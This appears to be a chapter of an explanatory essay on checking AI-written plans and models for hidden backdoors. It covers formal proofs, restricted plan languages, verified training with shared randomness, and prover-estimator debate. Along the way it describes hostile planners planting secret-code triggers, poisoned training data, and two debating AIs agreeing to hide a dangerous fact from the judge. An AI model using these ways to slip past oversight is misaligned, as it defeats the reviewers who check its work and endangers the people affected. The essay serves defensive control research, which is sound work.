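Choosing the rule is now often harder than proving that a program follows it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code of Signal, a messaging app, does what its specification requires. AI agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean, but the researchers say most of their own effort went into the specifications.

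A written rule helps reviewers find bugs even without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and Rust* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs. With only the source code, it found 8 by writing informal proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, it found all 21 by writing informal proofs and 20 by reviewing the code. Real reviewers should expect a smaller improvement, because the researchers already knew which rule to supply.

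Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads a program in one proof language and generates the statement that any correct translation into another must satisfy. If the reviewer trusts the original, a proof that the new version behaves identically rules out every backdoor the translator might have added, without anyone having to list the possible harms. But if the original has a backdoor, a correct translation will have it too.

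A proof can also miss a fault because of what its theorem assumes. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examines SP1 Hypercube, a system that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Its makers had announced proofs for 62 machine instructions. One of these, a jump, should add two numbers and then set the last binary digit of the total to zero, but SP1 skipped the second step. The theorem assumed that the total was a multiple of four, which always ends in a binary zero, so the proof held despite the missing step. An ordinary set of tests exposed the error.

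This was apparently an honest mistake, and the assumption was marked as unproved in a code comment. A hostile generator could do the same thing deliberately, so a reviewer has to read a theorem's assumptions as carefully as its conclusion.

### A language too simple for secrets

The reviewer can also require plans to be written in a language that a program can check. Linux does this for small programs that users want to run inside the core of the operating system, which they must submit in a form called eBPF. A verifier examines the possible paths through each program and rejects any program unless it can establish that the program will finish and won't touch forbidden memory. It also rejects some safe programs, and early versions allowed no loops. The reviewer has to trust the verifier too, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a previously undisclosed bug in the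 one Linux uses.

A language for writing the chemical plant's plans might allow only conditions that compare a sensor reading with a fixed threshold. Suppose a plan uses three 16-bit sensors, which have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of readings. If the plan contains seven thresholds for the first sensor, seven for the second and six for the third, they divide the sensors' ranges into eight, eight and seven intervals, so the plan can distinguish only 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 cases. A reviewer can check all of them, including any case that singles out one secret combination of readings.

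This works only if the plan can't combine too many readings. A set of 128 on-off switches has 2¹²⁸ combinations, enough for a secret code. Limiting each instruction to a few readings doesn't solve the problem. In the safety-valve plans from planning theory, each action can depend on just three facts, but working out whether the actions together will close the valve is still as hard as SAT.

The reviewer can avoid that calculation with a stricter rule, such as requiring every plan to end by closing the valve unconditionally. This would reject some safe plans, but an honest planner could satisfy the rule by adding one line.

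A bigger drawback is that many useful plans can't be written in such a language. Nobody could express a negotiation with a supplier as a list of thresholds. One compromise is to let an unrestricted AI model choose actions within limits that a simple, checked program enforces. For example, a model might choose the temperature of a tank while the program keeps it between 60 and 80 degrees. A backdoor in the model could then do no more damage than a wrong temperature within that range would.

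### Evidence of how the artifact was made

To exclude the Fourier-feature backdoor without banning such networks altogether, a bank needs evidence about where the random weights came from.

Verifying a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product in the 1970s. To check that AB = C, the reviewer picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplication needs 10¹² multiplications. Twenty checks need about 6 × 10⁹ and miss an error less than one time in a million. Systems such as SP1 apply more elaborate checks to whole programs.

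The check must also cover the random numbers, because the white-box backdoors tamper only with those. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together.

Two parties who don't trust each other can use a method that Manuel Blum published in 1981:

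1. The bank picks a random string of bits and sends Snoogle a commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope, because Snoogle can't see the string and the bank can't change it.
2. Snoogle picks a string of its own and sends it to the bank.
3. The bank opens its commitment. Both sides combine the strings by writing 0 wherever the bits match and 1 wherever they differ.

The result is random if at least one of the two, the bank or Snoogle, chose its string at random. Without the commitment, Snoogle could look at the bank's string and then pick its own to produce the weights it wanted. An agreed formula turns the shared bits into Gaussian weights, and the bank can repeat the calculation to check it.

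Evidence of this kind can settle questions that inspection can't. If the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG had calculated Q by hashing a published phrase, anyone could have repeated the calculation, and the designers would have had no feasible way to learn the secret number d.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing the proof for a whole training run takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method works if the bank needs only computing power, but often the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise. They consider this the more serious gap, because a proof that Snoogle followed its own recipe doesn't establish that the recipe is safe.

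Snoogle could, for example, recommend poisoned training data. But if it can influence the model only through the labels, Kaneko's theorem implies that the backdoor gives it no cryptographic advantage. Verified training with shared random numbers could therefore limit Snoogle to backdoors that a reviewer with enough examples can learn to recognise.

Records help more with parts of a plan that should be generated in a simple way, such as passwords and keys, than with the plan as a whole. A reviewer might use a log to establish which AI wrote the plan, from what prompt and with what random numbers, but if the planner is hostile, an accurate log doesn't make its plan safe.

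### Debate before a weaker judge

Many claims about plans are too vague to prove formally. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate such claims before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI defends the change, and the other claims that a particular function will return the wrong value. They narrow the dispute until it depends on which version of a library the company has installed. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

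The debaters follow only one branch of the argument because the whole argument may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument an AI can check in a few steps may become impossibly long when broken into steps a person can judge.

This shortcut has a weakness. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

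Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent doesn't know which claim to challenge. If the opponent picks a range with no factors, the dishonest debater wins by defending a true statement. (Here the opponent could simply show the judge the test, but other arguments may have no such shortcut.)

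Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the critic, called the estimator, to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it gets the direction of the error right, and loses points if it gets the direction wrong. Before the last step, the error is the difference between the estimate for a claim and the value implied by the estimates for its parts.

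Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say the whole argument is certainly wrong, but each claim has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, and the prover gains little by challenging them because it will probably pick a true claim, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover divides that claim into ten more, the estimator can give each a 99% chance, which is one point too low. The prover has to know where the estimator is wrong to gain much.

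Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that uses limited extra computation and keeps the prover's average winnings low if it is dishonest. The first version of their main theorem contained an error, which three new co-authors found and corrected.

An honest prover can also win, provided that it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is "ρ-stable" if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. If two of those eight, chosen at random, are mistaken, the majority disappears. Each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If an argument instead has twelve steps that must all be right, one mistake at a random step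 invalidates it. Each step has only a 1/12 chance of being wrong, so ρ = 12.

An argument with q parts always satisfies the definition with ρ = q, because the conclusion can't be wrong unless at least one part is. Instability therefore increases the computation a debate needs without making the debate impossible. If the argument has d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover average winnings of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With three levels, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/20,736 for ρ = 12. The estimator has to keep dishonest winnings below these amounts, and the bound on its computation is about 6,600 times as large for ρ = 12 as for ρ = 4.

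The bound also contains a factor of q · 2^(3q), which is about 8 × 10¹¹ for twelve parts. In practice, debaters would have to divide each claim into very few parts, unless training found estimators that need much less computation than the proof guarantees.

If a prover argues that a plan has no trigger by dividing up the possible inputs, the argument is as unstable as an argument can be, because one bad input makes the claim false. An honest prover would need a different argument, perhaps one based on the plan's structure.

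The guarantee also holds only on average. At the equilibrium that training aims for, the prover is right with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. With ε = 1%, it could still be wrong about nearly one plan in twenty, including the most dangerous one. The theorem also assumes that the prover works only from the question, while the estimator can consult the prover's strategy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a planner who wrote the plan around a secret code and kept a copy of that code.

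### Which demand would exclude the valve clause?

The poison-gas plan contained the instruction to open a valve if the sensor reads a value s for which G(s) = y. A language limited to thresholds on a few sensors would exclude that instruction, because nobody could write G in it.

The reviewer could also exclude this clause by demanding proof that the valve never opens. In the live version the valve can open, so no proof exists. In the inert version, where y is random, the valve almost certainly never opens. But a planner who could efficiently prove this from y alone could use the same method to distinguish random strings from outputs of G, which is impossible if G is secure. The reviewer would therefore reject both versions, and would lose nothing, because no honest planner needs this clause.

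In a debate, an efficient critic could not find the secret reading, but it could still ask what the clause was for. The planner could make the clause harmless by setting y to a jointly generated random string, because almost certainly no reading would match it.

The steam valve with an emergency code is more difficult, because honest plans contain the same clause. Banning cryptographic functions would rule out the code, but also every plan that checks a digital signature before obeying a remote command, which might make the plant easier for outsiders to attack. A proof that the valve opens only when someone enters the code doesn't help, because that is true even if the planner has kept a copy of the code.

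Here the reviewer should ask where the code came from. If the manager generates the code s and gives the planner only G(s), the planner never has a copy of s. The reviewer could also keep the limited language and add a single approved condition, "the manager has authorised this", which a separately built login system would check. Honest plans could then still have an emergency code, as long as nobody needed a type of authorisation the system didn't support.

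### The property and the world

A proof covers only the stated property, within an assumed model of the world. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about AI-written proofs of software. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. If malicious code elsewhere in the Signal app copied people's messages, the proof for the app's encryption code probably wouldn't expose it.

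In April 2026, KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million through such a gap. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software, says that every audited component on the blockchain behaved as specified. The attackers had compromised systems around those components.

A model for checking plans would have to describe chemicals and people as well as computers. Using a model in which two cleaning products don't react, a planner could give a valid proof that the plan to mix them produces no poisonous gas, and the cleaners would still be in danger. If the planner supplies the model, the reviewer has to distrust it as much as the plan. If the reviewer writes it, they need to already know about the reaction or find someone who does.

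The other kinds of evidence have the same limit. A language checker relies on a description of what each permitted action does, and a record of training is reassuring only if the agreed method is safe. In a debate, the judge must be able to answer the final question correctly, and two AIs that know about the reaction might agree not to mention it.
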